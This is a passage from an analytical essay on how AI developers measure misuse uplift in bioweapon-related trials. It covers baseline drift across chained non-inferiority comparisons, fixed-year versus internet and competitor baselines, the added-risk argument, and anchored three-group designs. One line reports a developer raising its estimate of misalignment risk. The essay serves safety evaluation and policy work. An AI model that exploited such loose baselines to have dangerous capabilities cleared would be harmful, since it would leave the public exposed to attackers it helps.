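If a developer clears each new model whose uplift is less than 1.2 times its predecessor's, then after ten releases uplift could grow to about 6.2 times (1.2¹⁰) that of the original model. In Anthropic's trial, the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7 had an uplift of 1.53, and the company regarded 2.8 as the upper limit of acceptable risk. If uplift then grew by a factor of 1.2 with each release, it would reach 1.84, 2.20, 2.64 and 3.17, exceeding that limit at the fourth successor.

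Actual drift should be smaller than the limit of 6.2, because most models that pass a proper non-inferiority test will be some way below the margin. Ten steps of 1.1, for example, would give a factor of 2.6. But a developer that requires only "no significant difference" from the previous model sets no limit on drift.

AI models are more prone to this kind of drift than drugs are. Trying to make a drug more effective works against biocreep, whereas trying to make an AI model more capable adds to the drift, because the same improvements may help attackers. The closest simulated condition is the one in which each new drug tends to be slightly worse than the current standard.

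Sampling errors also accumulate along a chain of comparisons. If each comparison between neighbouring models has a standard error of 0.05 on the log scale, a chain of ten has a standard error of √10 × 0.05 = 0.16. The 95% interval for the total change then extends by a factor of 1.36 in each direction. Comparing the newest model directly with the first would reduce that factor to 1.10.

### Four baselines

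The choice of baseline can matter more than trial size. Suppose novices using a new model succeed at a task 36% of the time. The success rates for the comparison groups below are invented.

| Baseline | What the developer can learn | Success rate | Uplift of the new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools available in a fixed year | How much better people do than they could have done then | 10% | 3.6 |
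| Today's internet, without an AI assistant | How much the model helps someone who would otherwise use no assistant | 15% | 2.4 |
| The developer's previous model | How much this release adds to the last one | 30% | 1.2 |
| The best model already public | How much this release adds to what attackers can already get | 33% | 1.09 |

With a twofold margin, the model fails against the first two baselines even before allowing for sampling error. It could easily pass against the other two.

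One way to keep a baseline from drifting is to fix it to a year. In its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic measured success in making weapons against what people could achieve with "tools available in 2023". OpenAI's framework uses 2021. Taken literally, only Anthropic's baseline of the two includes a capable chatbot, because OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023.

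Tying the baseline to a fixed year prevents drift, but that year's conditions become harder to reproduce. Researchers can block AI services and supply an archived copy of the web, but they cannot easily recruit people whose habits and knowledge date from 2021. They can instead keep old results. Anthropic compared its models' answers to 33 questions about biological weapons with answers that novices, people with relevant degrees and experts had given in summer 2024. Stored answers are useful only if they are marked the same way as new ones. When Deloitte updated its marking scheme for the uplift trial, it had to re-mark Sonnet 3.7's results before anyone could compare them with Opus 4's.

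The main weakness of a fixed-year baseline is that a developer cannot tell from it whether restricting a model would still do any good. By 2030, a model might exceed a 2021 threshold by giving help that is already freely available.

**Today's internet** is what the control group usually gets in an uplift trial, and it is easy to provide. But it now contains a lot of AI. Google began placing AI-written summaries above its ordinary search results in the United States in 2024, so people may get an AI's help without opening a chatbot. If such summaries explained the whole rise from 10% to 15% in the table, they would have cut the new model's uplift from 3.6 to 2.4 without making the model any less dangerous.

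Non-inferiority tests are sensitive to this kind of contamination. In drug trials, according to *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*, if only 10% of participants switch to the other group's treatment, the chance of a false pass can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%. AI summaries are probably less helpful than a full assistant, but they can reach everyone in the control group.

Whether to remove the summaries depends on the estimand. A developer that wants to know what its model adds to ordinary web use in 2026 should leave them in. One that wants to know how much AI helps attackers altogether should block them and check the participants' browsing records. The developer should report which it did, since "internet only" could describe either setup.

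**The previous model.** Developers can often make this comparison cheaply, without human participants, but the baseline moves with every release.

**The best public model** changes even faster as a baseline, and other companies control it. It is also easy to misapply. Suppose novices using the public model in the table succeed 33% of the time when it does not refuse, but only 18% of the time when refusals are counted. A new model tested without safeguards then has an uplift of 2 over what attackers can actually get, not 1.09. The developer has to compare both models as attackers would find them.

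### The case for counting only added risk

A release decision can change only the risk that the release adds. In the earlier invented example, biological attacks would kill an expected 500 people a year without AI. If a public model with few safeguards already triples attackers' chance of success, the expected toll is 1,500 a year. A new model that raises the factor to 3.1 adds 50 deaths. If we compared the new model with internet access alone, we would attribute 1,050 deaths to it, but 1,000 of those would occur even if the developer never released it. Restricting the model would also inconvenience every biologist who wanted to use it.

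This is a good argument about a single release, but it works badly as a general rule. If two developers take turns releasing models, each with 1.2 times the uplift of the other's latest model, the uplift grows 6.2-fold in ten releases. Each developer can truthfully say that it never added more than 20% to what was already available.

Every developer can also use the argument to excuse itself at the same time. Suppose three companies offer equally capable models, each of which triples attackers' chance of success. Withdrawing one model would save nobody, since attackers would use another, but withdrawing all three would save 1,000 people a year. None of the three companies has a reason to act under the added-risk calculation, although together they cause all the extra deaths.

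A public model that people can download is a more defensible baseline than a competitor's hosted service. A company can withdraw a model on its own servers or add safeguards to it, so the service may be safer next month, but the company cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded.

### What companies allow

Google and Anthropic can consider other companies' models in their decisions, though Anthropic requires extra approval if the case relies heavily on them. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company relax its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI must announce the change, judge that it does not meaningfully add to the overall risk, and remain more protective than the other developer. The last condition keeps OpenAI from dropping to the other developer's level, but OpenAI's standard still depends on a less careful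 competitor's.

Anthropic's regular risk reports are a partial safeguard against overlooking total risk. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, notes that the reports are meant to cover the absolute risk from the company's models, even where those models add little to the risk from everyone else's. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Readers can see from these labels that the estimate rose, but not by how much. If Anthropic had reported only whether each model was riskier than the last, readers could have missed a gradual rise.

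Anthropic has also compared a release with a stronger model that it had withheld. The commentary *Claude Opus 4.8 the system card* reports that Anthropic repeatedly pointed out that its Mythos model was more capable than Opus 4.8, and skipped much of the manual testing on that basis. The commentary accepts that Opus 4.8 would not add much risk, given that Mythos would soon be available too, but raises a concern about double counting because Anthropic had held Mythos back as too dangerous.

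The fact that a model is weaker than one too dangerous to release is no evidence that it is safe to release. Attackers also can't use a withheld model, so it cannot serve as the public baseline. Comparing a new model with a stronger withheld one is sound only if the company has already shown that the stronger model would be safe under the safeguards the weaker one will have. Without this condition, companies could clear almost any model for release, because they will often have a stronger one in development.

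### Keeping an anchor

AI developers have a large advantage over drug companies because they can include an unaided group in any uplift trial they can afford. Someone who attempts a harmless laboratory task without a chatbot loses nothing, unlike a seriously ill patient on a placebo.

The best design has three groups: people without AI, people with an old model that the developer keeps as a fixed reference, and people with the new model. If the old model's uplift over the unaided group changes from one trial to the next, the participants, the internet or the marking has probably changed, and the developer knows not to compare the two trials directly.

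Between such trials, a developer can compare each new model with the anchor on automated tasks and multiply the ratios, as drug statisticians do. Suppose the upper end of the interval for the anchor's uplift is 2.0 and the margin is 2.8. The upper end of the interval for the new model's uplift relative to the anchor then has to be below 2.8/2.0 = 1.4. This limit is the same for the tenth release as for the first. It is valid only if the automated tasks track human uplift and the anchor's uplift has not changed. Both assumptions become less reliable over time, for instance because people get better at using chatbots, so the developer should repeat the human trial every year or two.

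The total uplift that society can tolerate may legitimately change. In the invented example, if better vaccines halved the deaths from a successful attack, the tolerable uplift would rise from twofold to threefold. The developer or its regulator should then raise the margin and publish the reason. If the baseline moves instead, the threshold can loosen by the same amount without anyone deciding to loosen it.

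If a model fails against the fixed baseline, comparing it with public models can still help the developer decide which safeguards would prevent harm and whether a restriction is worth the burden on legitimate users. The comparison cannot justify announcing that the model is below the capability threshold, because an equally dangerous competitor does not make the model less capable.
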